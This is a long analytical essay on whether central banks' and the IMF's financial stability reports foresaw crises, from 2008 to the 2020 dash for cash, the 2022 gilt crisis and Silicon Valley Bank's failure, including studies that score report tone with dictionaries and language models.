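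Leaving the United States unrated was a worse error than giving it the wrong rating, because the staff could have raised a low rating as evidence came in. When the IMF built a version of its ratings for advanced economies in 2009, the staff found that data available in 2006 would have marked the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland as at high risk of a crisis in 2007. The result overstates how well the method would have worked at the time, because its designers already knew which countries had got into trouble and could choose indicators that fit.

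### Iceland, the United States and the United Kingdom

Iceland's crisis should have been the easiest to anticipate. Its banks had grown from about 100% of national output in 2003 to almost 1,000% when the crisis began, far more than the state could rescue. In their 2007 review, IMF staff mentioned the banks' size but worried more about the economy overheating. They called the country's prospects "enviable" and thought the banks could withstand significant shocks. At the Board meeting, one director compared Iceland to a hedge fund that borrowed abroad to buy foreign assets. The IMF then left Iceland without a mission chief, the official who leads its country team, for about six months.

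In August 2008 the IMF issued two reports on Iceland. In one, its financial specialists relied on stress tests that suggested the banking system was resilient, and saw the banks' new deposits from foreign savers as a sign that their funding was becoming safer. In the other, its country economists warned of severe financial strain if foreign funding stayed scarce. Iceland's three big banks collapsed in October.

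The IMF mainly advised the United States to cut its government deficit. But an IMF department had found in 2006 that the country's external deficit moved with household saving and hardly at all with the government's budget. IMF staff usually shared the Federal Reserve's views on finance. They praised light regulation and first analysed sub-prime mortgages in July 2007, more than six months after problems had surfaced. Even then, they judged the core banks to be in a "sound financial position".

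The IMF also ran detailed examinations of countries' financial sectors, which were voluntary at the time. It repeatedly asked the United States to take part between 2004 and 2007, and the US authorities refused. One contributor to the evaluation, writing in a personal capacity for VoxEU, an economics commentary website, saw this as a sign of how little leverage the IMF had over its largest shareholder.

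An examination might not have helped much. The UK did agree to a follow-up in February 2006, and the team noticed that banks were lending more to sub-prime borrowers and relying more on wholesale funding, which later brought down Northern Rock. The team still described the UK banking system as one of the strongest among advanced economies. As in the Bank of England's reports, it identified the right risks but reached the wrong overall judgment. IMF staff also held up the US and UK approaches as models. They noted disapprovingly that cautious Canadian banks earned less than American ones. The evaluators observed that some of the restrictions the IMF wanted countries like Canada to remove had helped to protect those countries.

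The staff did better on Switzerland. In May 2007 they raised concerns about heavy borrowing by the two largest banks and the danger from a US housing slump, but they played down both risks in their main report on the country that year.

### Why the warnings failed

The evaluators listed several causes and admitted that ranking them was a matter of judgement. Most of the evidence comes from interviews after the crisis, when people had reason to blame the institution rather than themselves. Documents and surveys support some causes better than others.

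Most of the IMF's staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would largely correct themselves and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. Their standard models had only a rudimentary financial sector. This groupthink explains what they overlooked, but it fits poorly with the amount of disagreement on record. When staff argued in 2006 that new financial products had made banks safer, 10 of the 24 directors and many IMF departments thought the conclusion was too optimistic, but it still became the accepted view.

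The evaluators used "intellectual capture" to mean that IMF staff deferred to the officials whose policies they were reviewing, because those officials had better data and large teams of economists. One senior staff member said that IMF forecasts "rarely, if ever, contradict the Fed". The IMF's reports on the United States closely matched the Federal Reserve's views, which supports this explanation, although economists with the same training could also agree without either group deferring.

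IMF staff had weak incentives to dissent. Several senior staff said that expressing strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career". In a 2009 survey of one department, just under half of the economists agreed that the IMF listened to their ideas. Staff also saw no penalty for conventional assessments that turned out to be wrong.

The most concrete evidence concerns divisions between the IMF's departments. Almost half of the surveyed staff in departments responsible for individual countries seldom or never used the stability report, so its warnings had little chance of reaching the reviews of the United States or the UK. In the same survey, 64% of IMF staff saw little incentive to share information about particular countries. A senior official described negotiations of up to five days over who would sign a memo.

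Staff reported no overt political pressure over the United States, but some who worked on other large advanced economies described their final meetings with officials as negotiations over wording. The evaluators concluded that politics was not a major factor, except perhaps through self-censorship. That exception may be large, because governments have no reason to object to criticism that staff leave out.

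In their published response, the IMF staff accepted the main finding and the recommendations but disputed parts of the diagnosis. They said "groupthink" was as much a description as an explanation. They said they had considered the dissenters' arguments, weighed them against the much larger body of mainstream evidence, and reached the wrong judgment. They also pointed out that most financial experts of every background had missed the crisis, while the people the evaluators praised for foresight were mostly macroeconomists with American or British doctorates. Hiring a more varied staff might be wise, they argued, but the crisis did not prove that it was.

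The staff have a point about the word, but not all the warnings were considered in the way they describe. Nobody followed up the June 2006 paper, for example, so nobody weighed it against anything.

They also argued that missing data had severely hampered them, particularly on risks that banks kept off their balance sheets. The evaluators had already pointed out that the staff needed no new data for their $1 trillion estimate. Missing data was also a reason to be unsure about the banks, which the staff had called sound.

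The evaluators wanted the IMF to err more often on the side of emphasising risks. The staff's best objection, which some directors shared, was that this could lead to false alarms and warnings repeated out of routine. But the staff had already listed many of the right risks, and they could have estimated the size of those risks without adding more to the list.

### The Bank for International Settlements

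The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, has the best reputation for foresight of any official body in this period. In 2002 and 2003 its economists Claudio Borio, Philip Lowe and William White urged central banks to give more attention to how their interest rates affected credit and asset prices. National officials interviewed by the IMF's evaluators often named White among the few who had expressed grave concern. In July 2008 Third World Network, a campaigning research group, wrote that the BIS had been warning about credit and low interest rates for a decade.

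The BIS's last annual report before the crisis, the *77th Annual Report 2006/07* (2007), is more ambiguous. It came out on 24 June 2007, weeks before lending between banks seized up. It ends with four concerns: rising inflation, a sharper US slowdown, disruptive exchange-rate changes, and the possibility that a shock would have unexpected consequences when most assets were "priced to perfection". The economists admitted that they had limited ability to calculate how likely these were, and the overview gives no probabilities or dates. In the chapter on banks, they judged financial firms "well placed to withstand the likely sources of strain over the near term".

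Naked Capitalism's blog post *BIS warns of Great Depression dangers from credit spree* (2007) quotes the Daily Telegraph's account of a credit bubble that left the world more exposed to a 1930s-style slump than people understood. The BIS sentence quoted in the post makes a narrower point, that "virtually nobody foresaw" the Great Depression or the later crises in Japan and Southeast Asia, and that a period of exuberant growth without inflation had preceded each. This is a good reason to distrust calm periods, but the sentence does not forecast a crisis.

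The BIS identified the underlying vulnerability better than the IMF did. It also called for tighter monetary conditions and more restraint in government budgets, while the IMF largely endorsed US monetary policy. But the BIS misjudged whether the banks could cope, as everyone else did. It also repeated its warnings for years without saying when trouble would come, so a central bank that heard them in 2003 could not have told whether the trouble was one year away or ten.

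### What changed after the crisis

The IMF extended the Vulnerability Exercise to advanced economies in 2009, and by 2011 it had separate versions for advanced, emerging and low-income countries. In September 2010 the Board made the stability assessment in its financial examinations compulsory for the 25 most important financial sectors, so the United States could no longer decline. Staff also began writing reports on how trouble in large economies might spread to others.

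The evaluators welcomed these steps but noted that the IMF had promised similar ones after earlier crises and had not always carried them out. A 1995 review of its work on Mexico had found that its culture discouraged frank discussion of risks, and a 2005 review had criticized divisions between its departments.

In 2014 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office published a follow-up review of how the IMF had handled the crisis itself. It found much to praise, including timely loans. The chapter on surveillance, *IMF Surveillance Following the Crisis*, credited the IMF's early call for governments to spend more with helping to shorten the recession. It considered the IMF's turn in 2010–11 towards cutting deficits in major advanced economies to be premature.

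The change most relevant to forecasting is the Early Warning Exercise, in which staff look for unlikely but severe dangers to the world economy and present the results privately to the Board and to a committee of finance ministers and central bank governors. In 2011 the IMF's managing director suggested publishing large parts of it. Secrecy may let staff be blunter, and it avoids frightening markets, but it also prevents outsiders from counting the correct warnings and false alarms.

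## What text analysis of many stability reports shows

Most assessments of the warnings before 2008 come from people who already knew how the crisis had turned out. They read a modest number of reports closely and decided which sentences counted as warnings. To rely less on that kind of judgement, other researchers have scored the tone of hundreds of stability reports and checked whether it became more negative before banks got into trouble.

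### How a report becomes a number

The usual method starts with a dictionary, a list of words marked as positive or negative. General-purpose dictionaries work poorly on central bank prose. "Confined" sounds bad in most settings, but in a stability report it nearly always means that trouble has not spread. "Default" mostly appears inside technical terms such as "credit default swap", and "crisis" usually refers to 2008 rather than to a future crisis.

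Correa, Garud and colleagues (2021) built their own list of positive and negative words for *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports*. A working paper of the same title (Correa, Garud and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. They gathered 1,082 reports that 66 institutions had published between 2000 and 2017. For each of 1,484 candidate words, they drew 25 random sentences, and two people independently judged whether the word was positive, negative or neutral. Two more readers helped with words the first two could not agree on. The final list had 96 positive and 295 negative words.

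A report's score is the number of negative words minus the number of positive words, divided by the number of words left after dropping fillers such as "the" and "of". A higher score means a gloomier report.

Two invented sentences show how the score works: "Banks reported losses and the contraction in lending deepened. Strains were confined to small lenders, and the large banks remain resilient." Removing the fillers leaves 14 words. If the list marks "losses", "contraction" and "strains" as negative, and "confined" and "resilient" as positive, the score is (3 − 2) / 14, or about 7%. Real reports score much lower because most of their words are neutral. UK reports averaged 1.8%, so negative words outnumbered positive ones by about 18 in every thousand words, excluding fillers.

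If "deepened" becomes "eased", the score stays at 7%, although the news is better. The method has a crude rule for words like "not" and "no", but otherwise it ignores context. Many such errors probably cancel out over a report of average length, which is 94 pages. Correa and colleagues also recalculated the scores a thousand times, each time deleting a random fifth of the dictionary, and the scores rose and fell in roughly the same pattern. The score therefore seems to measure reliably how gloomy a report sounds, but a report can sound gloomy because things have already gone wrong.

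### Tone before banking crises

The dates of the gloomiest reports suggest that this happens often. Correa and colleagues focused on 30 countries with at least one report a year from 2005 to 2017. In 21 of them, the score peaked within a year after Lehman Brothers collapsed. It peaked in the year before the collapse in only three: Germany, Chile and the UK. Even the UK's gloomiest report, in April 2008, came seven months after the run on Northern Rock. In that report, Bank of England staff judged that markets had overreacted and forecast that confidence would return. Spain's calmest report came out in May 2006, during the property boom that later ruined many of the country's savings banks.

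For their formal test, Correa and colleagues used a list of banking crises that other economists had compiled. They estimated how the probability of a crisis in each country and quarter changed with the tone of reports one to four quarters earlier. In the 2021 article, a rise of one percentage point in the tone score is followed by a rise of 29 percentage points in the probability of a crisis. That is a large effect, because a one-point change in tone is fairly ordinary, at about 1.3 times the typical variation within a country.

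The estimate is much less certain than it sounds. It was 24 points in the 2018 working paper but 18 in the 2017 version (Correa, Garud and colleagues, 2017), which covered 35 countries and a shorter period. Both results only just passed the loosest conventional test of statistical significance, which chance alone would pass up to one time in ten.

The lead time is also short. In the 2018 version, tone predicted crises one quarter ahead, but the estimates for two, three and four quarters ahead were indistinguishable from zero. The three- and four-quarter estimates were slightly negative, so the tone of reports was, if anything, a little calmer than usual about a year before a crisis. The one-quarter lead is approximate because the researchers carried each report's score forward until the next report came out.

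Neither working paper gives a false-alarm rate, but the size of the effect allows a rough guess. If a country starts with almost no chance of a crisis and a one-point rise in its score adds 29 percentage points, its probability of a crisis becomes around 30%. Taken at face value, about seven in ten such warnings would be false alarms. The warnings could still be useful to a regulator, because a banking crisis costs much more than a little extra caution, but they are far from reliable.

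The sample also contains few crises, and most of them were part of the 2008 crisis. When the same shock hits a dozen countries within a few months, the evidence is closer to one event than to twelve. Martin, Nagy Mohácsi and colleagues, in *Central bank communication on financial stability*, attribute the 29-point result mainly to that period.

Correa and colleagues tried to get around the shortage of crises by predicting turning points in lending, when credit stopped growing faster than its trend and fell back for at least a year. The tone of the reports predicted these up to three quarters ahead. But a turning point in lending may be harmless, so predicting one is weaker evidence than predicting a crisis.

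### The ECB's review, scored in three ways

The ECB study of May 2026 (Fell and colleagues, 2026) covers a single publication over a longer period, scoring all 43 issues of the ECB's own *Financial Stability Review* from 2004 to 2025. It used Correa and colleagues' dictionary and two methods that take whole sentences into account. FinBERT, a language model trained on financial news, labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral. A more recent GPT model followed written instructions to decide whether a sentence expresses a judgement about financial risk, then whether it looks backward or forward, and then whether it implies that risk is rising or falling. About half of the sentences contained no judgement about risk.

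The methods largely agreed on when the ECB's tone became more negative or more positive. The correlation (1 would be perfect agreement) was 0.82 between the dictionary and GPT, 0.73 between GPT and FinBERT, and 0.84 between FinBERT and the dictionary. So it does not matter much that the dictionary ignores context, at least for the ECB. It may matter more elsewhere. Martin and colleagues compared the same dictionary with a GPT model on 319 report summaries from nine central banks, and the correlation was above 0.5 for only seven of the banks.

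Agreement between the methods is evidence that they measure the ECB's tone correctly. It is no evidence that the tone was right.

To see whether tone gave any warning, Fell and colleagues aligned several episodes of financial stress by the quarter in which stress peaked, then plotted the median score in the quarters before and after. The reports grew gloomier before the peak and less gloomy after it. But aligning the episodes by their peak rather than their start makes the warning look earlier than it was. If stress peaked in the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman failed, a gloomy report from June 2008 appears on the chart two quarters before the event. Yet by June 2008 Northern Rock had been nationalised and Bear Stearns had collapsed, so newspaper coverage alone would have been enough to justify a gloomy report.

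Another, smaller problem with the chart is that the researchers filled in the quarters between the half-yearly issues by drawing a straight line from one score to the next. If the June issue scores 1 and the December issue, written after a crash, scores 3, the chart gives September a score of 2, although the ECB had published nothing since June. September's score therefore depends partly on a report written after September. Correa and colleagues avoided this by carrying old scores forward.

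A fairer chart would date each episode from the first clear sign of trouble and use only reports already published by then. With so few episodes, it still could not prove much, but reports that grew gloomier before that date would be a real warning.

Martin and colleagues found that the ECB's reviews were on balance worried in tone in every year since 2004, so only changes in the level of worry are informative. The Austrian central bank's reports, by contrast, were distinctly cheerful in tone before 2008, even though Austrian banks owned a large share of the banks in central and eastern Europe, where most central banks were more concerned. Sweden's Riksbank warned about Swedish banks' lending in the Baltics in the same years, so a home country's inability to see risks abroad does not fully explain the difference.

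Fell and colleagues propose a more modest use for the scores. While a review is being drafted, editors could compare each chapter's tone with the risk ranking staff had already agreed on, and recheck any text that had become more cheerful without a change in the analysis. This would not improve the analysis, but it might have helped with reports like the Bank of England's from April 2007, whose chapters had a more worried tone than the headline.

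### A newspaper indicator for triggers

The same ECB study also tries to measure triggers, which central banks mostly avoid. *A SPOT in the dark*, by Kellner, Lang and colleagues, describes this work more fully. SPOT stands for the severity and probability of triggers. The researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to process about 1.1 million *Financial Times* articles from 2005 onwards in stages. The model first discarded articles that were not mainly about economics or finance, then picked out those that pointed to an event that could badly damage the euro area within a year. For each of these, it rated the event's probability and severity from 0 to 3 and gave a likely date and a cause.

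The indicator is the average of probability times severity across all the economic articles, with articles that describe no trigger counted as zero. If 50 of 1,000 articles describe a possible trigger, and each scores 2 for probability and 3 for severity, the indicator is 50 × 6 / 1,000, or 0.3. It peaked around the start of the 2008 crisis, the euro area debt crisis of 2011, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

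The researchers also tested the newspaper indicator on economic growth. For each euro area country, they estimated the rate that growth over the next year had a one-in-ten chance of falling below. They began with an equation containing only current growth and a measure of financial vulnerability, then added the indicator and used tick loss, a standard penalty for errors in such estimates, to measure how much the fit improved. The indicator improved the fit more than well-known indexes of geopolitical risk, policy uncertainty and market stress did. It helped most in combination with measures of vulnerability, as one would expect if crises need both a weakness and a trigger.

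This is the study's most interesting result, but also the one that hindsight could most easily have produced. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini on text up to 2023, so its training data covered the 2008 crisis, the debt crisis, the pandemic and the invasion. When it rates an article from the summer of 2007 about a bank in difficulty, it may rate the danger as severe because so many later texts, which readers in 2007 did not have, connect that bank with a disaster. The same bias could affect the tone scores. GPT found more risk in the ECB's reviews before 2008 than the other methods did. Fell and colleagues attribute this to GPT ignoring sentences that contain no judgement. They may be right, but a model trained on histories of the crisis would also tend to find more risk there.

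The researchers acknowledge the problem for the newspaper indicator and say they reduced it by wording the instructions carefully. Instructions are a weak remedy because it is hard to check whether the model's answers still draw on what it learned in training. As a partial check, *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026), which estimates bank risk from news, masked the names of eight banks and other identifying details. The estimates with and without masking differed by roughly 12–14%. Masking still leaves plenty of clues, because an article about the largest bankruptcy in American history is recognisable without the name Lehman. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged the problem.

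The cleanest test is on events after the training data ends, because hindsight cannot explain the indicator's response to them. The ECB's series runs to April 2026, and the indicator jumped during the trade tensions of 2025 and again with the war in the Middle East in 2026. But it jumped as those events happened, when the newspapers were full of them. The growth test stops in early 2024, so almost all of it falls in years that the training data covered. It also measured how well the equation fits the whole period at once, instead of forecasting each year using only what people knew at the time. We don't yet know whether the indicator can warn of anything in advance, but a few more years of data could answer that.

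### A central bank's powers and its tone

A stability report contains what a central bank chose to publish, which may differ from what its staff believe. Londono, Claessens and Correa (2021), in *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications*, list reasons for this. The law may forbid staff to reveal what they know about particular banks. They may fear setting off the crisis they are worried about. Or they may be confident they can deal with the problem by other means and see no need to alarm anyone.

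The third reason can be tested, because central banks differ in their powers. Londono and colleagues compared 24 of them using the same tone scores. Some sat on a financial stability committee with other agencies, and some of these committees could themselves impose measures such as higher capital requirements. Others had no committee seat, did not supervise banks, and could do little except publish. When financial news worsened, central banks on committees wrote calmer reports than the rest.

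For central banks without such powers, gloomier reports were more often followed by a turning point in lending. For those on committees with real tools, gloomier reports were associated with a lower chance of a turning point, and regulators tended to tighten the rules afterwards. This fits the argument that a warning can prevent what it warns of, and it is better evidence than most because there is a record of the action taken. Still, countries did not get these committees at random. Those with strong ones may have had more capable regulators, who would have contained the problem regardless of the report.

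The finding makes it risky to compare tone across countries, because a calm report could mean that a powerful central bank is dealing with the danger or that a weak one has not noticed it.

Differences in powers may also explain the link that Čihák and three co-authors found between clearer reports and more stable systems. Clarity is different from foresight, since a central bank can explain clearly in every issue why its banks are safe and still be wrong.

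### Credit growth as the yardstick

A review shows skill only if it beats a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could follow. The usual baseline for banking crises is the credit gap, which is total lending to households and companies as a share of national output, minus the long-run trend of that share. If lending is 180% of output and the trend is 165%, the gap is 15 points. A large gap means borrowing has run far ahead of its usual pace, and calculating it doesn't require reading any reports.

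In their 2017 version, Correa and colleagues compared the two using the area under the curve. This is the chance that an indicator gave a higher reading in a randomly chosen quarter with a crisis than in a randomly chosen quarter without one. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect indicator scores 1. They also included the debt service ratio, the share of income that companies spend on repaying debt.

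| Indicator | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of reports | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Credit gap | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Debt service ratio | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

In Correa and colleagues' own table, tone predicted crises slightly worse than these two common indicators one quarter ahead and much worse four quarters ahead, when it did no better than chance. They concluded that tone was the better predictor because it just reached statistical significance and the other two did not. Combining all three raised the area to 0.70 one quarter ahead, so tone may add something shortly before a crisis.

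The credit gap is not impressive either. The paper gives no hit or false-alarm rates at any threshold, but they can be estimated from the area. If readings before crises and in calm times follow bell curves of the same width, an area of 0.66 means that a regulator who tightened the rules at a threshold low enough to catch two-thirds of crises would also tighten them in about 44% of calm quarters. For tone, at 0.64, the figure would be about 47%.

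Much of the information in the reports may come from the credit figures. In the 2018 version, reports became gloomier a year after the credit gap widened, but the gap did not change significantly after reports became gloomier. Four quarters ahead, which is how much notice banks get of a higher countercyclical buffer, the credit gap still gave a weak signal, while the tone of the reports gave none.

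## Stability reports and the financial shocks of 2020, 2022 and 2023

A tone score can show that a report was gloomy, but it takes a close reading to tell whether its writers were worried about the right thing. The shocks of 2020, 2022 and 2023 are good cases to study this way. By 2020 central banks had spent a decade learning from the 2008 crisis. They had better data and tougher stress tests, and the Federal Reserve had been publishing a stability report since November 2018.

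### March 2020: the rush for cash

As COVID-19 spread in March 2020, companies and investors all wanted cash at once. In most panics, investors buy US government bonds (Treasuries), which pushes up their price. This time, so many holders sold Treasuries for cash that prices fell along with shares for about a week.

Hedge funds added to the selling. Many had bought Treasuries with money borrowed for days at a time and had sold futures, which are contracts to deliver the same bonds later at a slightly higher price. The profit on each bond is tiny, so the trade is worthwhile only with heavy borrowing. When prices swung, exchanges demanded more collateral on the futures, and the funds sold bonds to raise it. Dealers, who normally buy bonds and hold them until they find another buyer, had little capacity to buy more. Investors also pulled money out of money market funds that held company debt.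 The Federal Reserve ended the panic by buying over $1 trillion of Treasuries within weeks and reviving its emergency lending.

In November 2019, four months before the March 2020 market turmoil, the Federal Reserve called the core of the financial sector resilient, with "leverage low and funding risk limited", as quoted in ABA Banking Journal's *Fed* (2019). It also described the total of the liabilities most vulnerable to runs as "modest". It noted that hedge funds were borrowing a lot compared with the previous five years, although in May 2019 it had thought their borrowing was declining modestly (Federal Reserve, *Leverage in the financial sector*).

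The 24 market contacts surveyed for the November 2019 report came closer, ranking a sharp loss of market liquidity third, behind trade disputes and monetary policy. The Federal Reserve added a box on trading conditions in Treasuries. Some contacts pointed out that a few dealers dominated certain markets and that high-frequency traders tend to withdraw under stress.

The report's failure to foresee the trigger is a minor fault. Its discussion of near-term dangers covers Brexit, Hong Kong, Argentina and Turkey, but not a pandemic. It identified some of the weaknesses, including hedge fund borrowing and fragile liquidity, but did not suggest that investors might dump the safest asset in the world. It gave no estimate of likelihood. Its description of funding risk as "limited" seriously underestimated the severity for funds and markets, but was fair for the banks, which coped with a great deal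 of official help. The four months between the report and the crisis left little time to act.

### September 2022: pension funds and UK government bonds

Many British pension schemes promise members a fixed income for life. When long-term interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to keep that promise. UK government bonds, called gilts, help protect schemes because their prices rise when rates fall. But schemes in deficit also wanted shares, which they hoped would earn more, so they borrowed to hold extra gilts, a strategy called liability-driven investment (LDI). By 2022 there was over £1 trillion in these strategies, according to a letter from the Bank of England's deputy governor to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Cunliffe, 2022).

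Suppose an LDI fund holds £100 of gilts, half of them bought with borrowed money. If gilt prices fall by 30%, the gilts are worth £70, the debt is still £50, and the fund's capital has fallen from £50 to £20. To get its debt back down to half the value of its gilts, the fund has to sell £30 of gilts, over 40% of what it has left, or ask the pension schemes for more money. The schemes might be better off overall, since the cost of their future pensions has fallen too, but that gain doesn't give them cash to send the fund that week.

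On 23 September 2022 the government announced a package of tax cuts, and long-term gilt yields, which move opposite to prices, rose by about 30 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). By Monday evening the 30-year yield was up by more than 80 basis points. Fund managers told the Bank that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a market that usually traded £12 billion a day. Pooled funds were the worst affected, because they had many small pension schemes as investors and couldn't collect money from them fast enough. By Tuesday evening several managers expected their funds to be worth less than nothing. On Wednesday the Bank announced that it would buy gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day. The Bank bought only £3.7 billion of gilts in its first six auctions.

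The Bank had seen the weakness four years earlier. In its November 2018 report, the Bank of England (2018) devoted a chapter to borrowing by institutions other than banks, including pension funds. Staff studied 103 insurers, pension funds, investment funds and hedge funds, with about £1.8 trillion of assets, and estimated how much collateral they would have to hand over on their interest-rate derivatives if rates jumped.

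| Jump in interest rates | Shortfall of liquid assets |
|---|---|
| 25 basis points | £0.16 billion |
| 50 basis points | £0.43 billion |
| 100 basis points | £1.43 billion |

The staff calculated the shortfall firm by firm, so one fund's spare cash did not offset another's shortage. This was an improvement on the Bank's estimates from 2006 and 2007, which added up losses across banks. Even in the worst case, the shortfall was 9% of the collateral demanded. The Bank concluded that there appeared to be "no major systemic vulnerability" from these collateral calls.

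In September 2022 the 30-year yield rose by 160 basis points in a few days, or by 130 according to a Bank official's speech two months later, published by the BIS. Cunliffe pointed out that the largest daily rise on record before that week was 29 basis points, and that other tests had also stopped at 100. Pensions Expert's *BoE acted to prevent a gilt market fire sale MPs told* reports that he told MPs the same about most pension schemes. This defence is fair but limited. In 2018 staff had found no day or week since 1990 in which ten-year swap rates, which are closely related to gilt yields, rose by 100 basis points, and they put the chance of such a rise within a month at one in a thousand.

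The test had other problems besides the size of the jump. The staff tested only derivatives, although the same chapter explains that the most common LDI strategy was to borrow cash against gilts through repo, a type of short-term secured loan. Lenders also demand more collateral on those loans when gilts fall, and the staff acknowledged leaving these calls out. They covered only UK institutions, and LDI funds are mostly based abroad, so the pooled funds that got into trouble were probably not in the sample. They also counted government bonds among the firms' liquid assets. To check whether forced sales would matter, they compared the shortfall with trading in corporate bonds, but in 2022 the gilt market seized up. A test of 160 basis points with the same gaps might well have been reassuring too.

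After the warning, officials mostly monitored the risk. The committee responsible for the report saw no need to recommend changing which firms were regulated, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee Meetings* (2018). The governor and the finance minister discussed the assessment in December 2018. The Bank did not regulate pension schemes or LDI managers, so it worked with the bodies that did. The Pensions Regulator surveyed schemes in 2019 and told Pensions Expert that it was researching the subject. In his account of these years, Cunliffe also describes work on how schemes manage their need for cash, but no borrowing limit or minimum cushion.

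The Bank deserves much credit for listing this danger in specific terms. Its likelihood estimate was defensible on past data, although the rush for cash in March 2020, when gilt yields also jumped, was a reason to revisit it. It got the severity badly wrong. Action was taken, but it was weak, and the reassuring test result probably helps to explain why nobody treated the matter as urgent.

### March 2023: Silicon Valley Bank

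Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for technology start-ups and their investors. Over 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance, so those customers could lose money if it failed. When deposits poured in during 2020 and 2021, the bank bought long-dated bonds at very low rates. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth only about $80 per $100 once new bonds pay 4%. A bank that holds the bond for ten years gets its $100 back, and accounting rules let it ignore the loss in the meantime, but if customers want their money sooner, it has to sell at $80.

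On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after. It had held over $200 billion in assets, and its failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific's summary of an inspector general's review. Signature Bank, in New York, failed within days, and the government guaranteed every deposit at both banks to stop the run from spreading.

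The Federal Reserve's November 2022 report covered both parts of this story, in separate chapters. In the chapter on borrowing by financial firms, it wrote that rising rates had caused "substantial" unrealised losses on banks' bonds, and that smaller banks did not have to count these losses in their regulatory capital. Silicon Valley Bank had this exemption. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve added that banks pay depositors less than market rates, so their deposits become more valuable as rates rise, which helps offset the bond losses.

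The buffer exists only as long as the depositors stay. If they leave, the bank loses the cheap funding just when it has to sell the bonds. Whether the losses were dangerous therefore depended on how likely depositors were to run, which belonged in the Federal Reserve's next chapter, *Funding Risks*. The chapter begins with the statement that funding risks at domestic banks "are low". Uninsured deposits appear as one row in a table, at $7.9 trillion, or 41% of everything the staff classed as vulnerable to runs, while the text discusses money market funds, bond funds and insurers. Stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, get their own heading and a box, although the whole market was worth $143 billion, less than a fiftieth of uninsured deposits.

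The Federal Reserve's reassurance about banks rested on their having plenty of liquid assets and borrowing little from wholesale lenders. Wholesale lenders had abandoned Northern Rock in 2007, so the Federal Reserve was checking for the previous kind of run. The main liquidity measure it cited applied only to the largest banks, and Silicon Valley Bank was also exempt from it. The stress tests it cited covered a severe recession, when interest rates usually fall and bonds gain value.

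Other officials were paying more attention. The 2022 annual report of the council of US financial regulators, published by the US Treasury, includes a box on how interest-rate risk was affecting banks, insurers and pension funds. The Federal Reserve's own supervisors had also found problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed.

In April 2023 the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. The review first blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and had not done enough about the problems they found. Barr also blamed a change in supervisory policy that had lowered standards, a conclusion that bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, counts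 among the review's most interesting and "most nebulous". Some caution is warranted because the change came before Barr took the job, though the inspector general's review later reached similar findings. Zahn (2023), in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*, adds that the review faulted officials for not anticipating that one such failure could threaten the whole system.

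The 2023 result is the worst of the three. The Federal Reserve reported banks' bond losses and uninsured deposits but never the danger they posed together, and its "low" rating was wrong on both likelihood and severity. Supervisors knew of weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank and acted too slowly. The law stops a central bank from naming a troubled bank in a public report, but the Federal Reserve could have described what would happen to banks with large bond losses if uninsured customers withdrew their money.

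### The surveys as ranked lists

The New York Fed's survey of market contacts is the closest thing to a ranking in these reports, and it covers risks over the next 12 to 18 months. The table gives the leading answers before each shock and in two later rounds. The 2024 ranking comes from investingLive's *The Fed's twice yearly Financial Stability Report highlights*, and the 61% figure for 2025 comes from a news report by Schroeder.

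| When contacts answered | Leading answers | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2019 | Trade disputes; monetary policy; loss of market liquidity | Rush for cash, March 2020 |
| January–April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine (77%); inflation and tighter monetary policy (68%) | Gilt crisis, September 2022 |
| August–October 2022 | Inflation and tighter monetary policy (62%); Russia's invasion (62%); market liquidity (54%); energy prices (54%) | US bank failures, March 2023 |
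| August–October 2024 | US government debt first; trade and inflation tied for fifth | US tariffs, April 2025 |
| September–October 2025 | Policy uncertainty (61%); geopolitical risks (48%) | War on Iran, February 2026 |

Rising interest rates were near the top of both lists in the 2022 rounds. They did most of the damage at Silicon Valley Bank and had already weakened the gilt market before the tax cuts. The contacts named the trigger in both cases, but the central banks misjudged how exposed the system was to it, even though stability reports are supposed to be better at assessing exposure than at predicting triggers. Neither pension funds nor bank runs appear on the 2022 lists, so the warning about "tighter monetary policy" gave investors no particular reason to examine Silicon Valley Bank.

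The contacts also tend to name whatever is in the news. Nobody cited strains in market liquidity in spring 2022. In the autumn 54% did, but that round was still open when the gilt market seized up. Trade was a leading worry in 2019 and dropped off the list after May 2020. It came back in autumn 2024 and was the top answer in April 2025, as tariffs dominated the headlines. By late October it was no longer listed separately. In 2026 contacts named an oil shock only after the war on Iran had begun. The autumn 2024 round is the best counterexample, since trade returned to the list months before the tariffs. With 24 respondents, though, one person's answer moves a percentage by about four points.

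### Warnings that did not come true

The same lists include many dangers that did not materialise. In autumn 2022, 42% of contacts named a conflict between China and Taiwan, up from 14% in the spring, but none had broken out by the end of the 18 months. The Federal Reserve also raised the possibility of energy rationing in Europe that winter, but there was no large-scale rationing. The trade dispute of 2019 and a no-deal Brexit did not cause a financial shock either. Because the question is about harm, a contact who named Taiwan might have thought a war unlikely, but readers of a ranked list are unlikely to allow for that.

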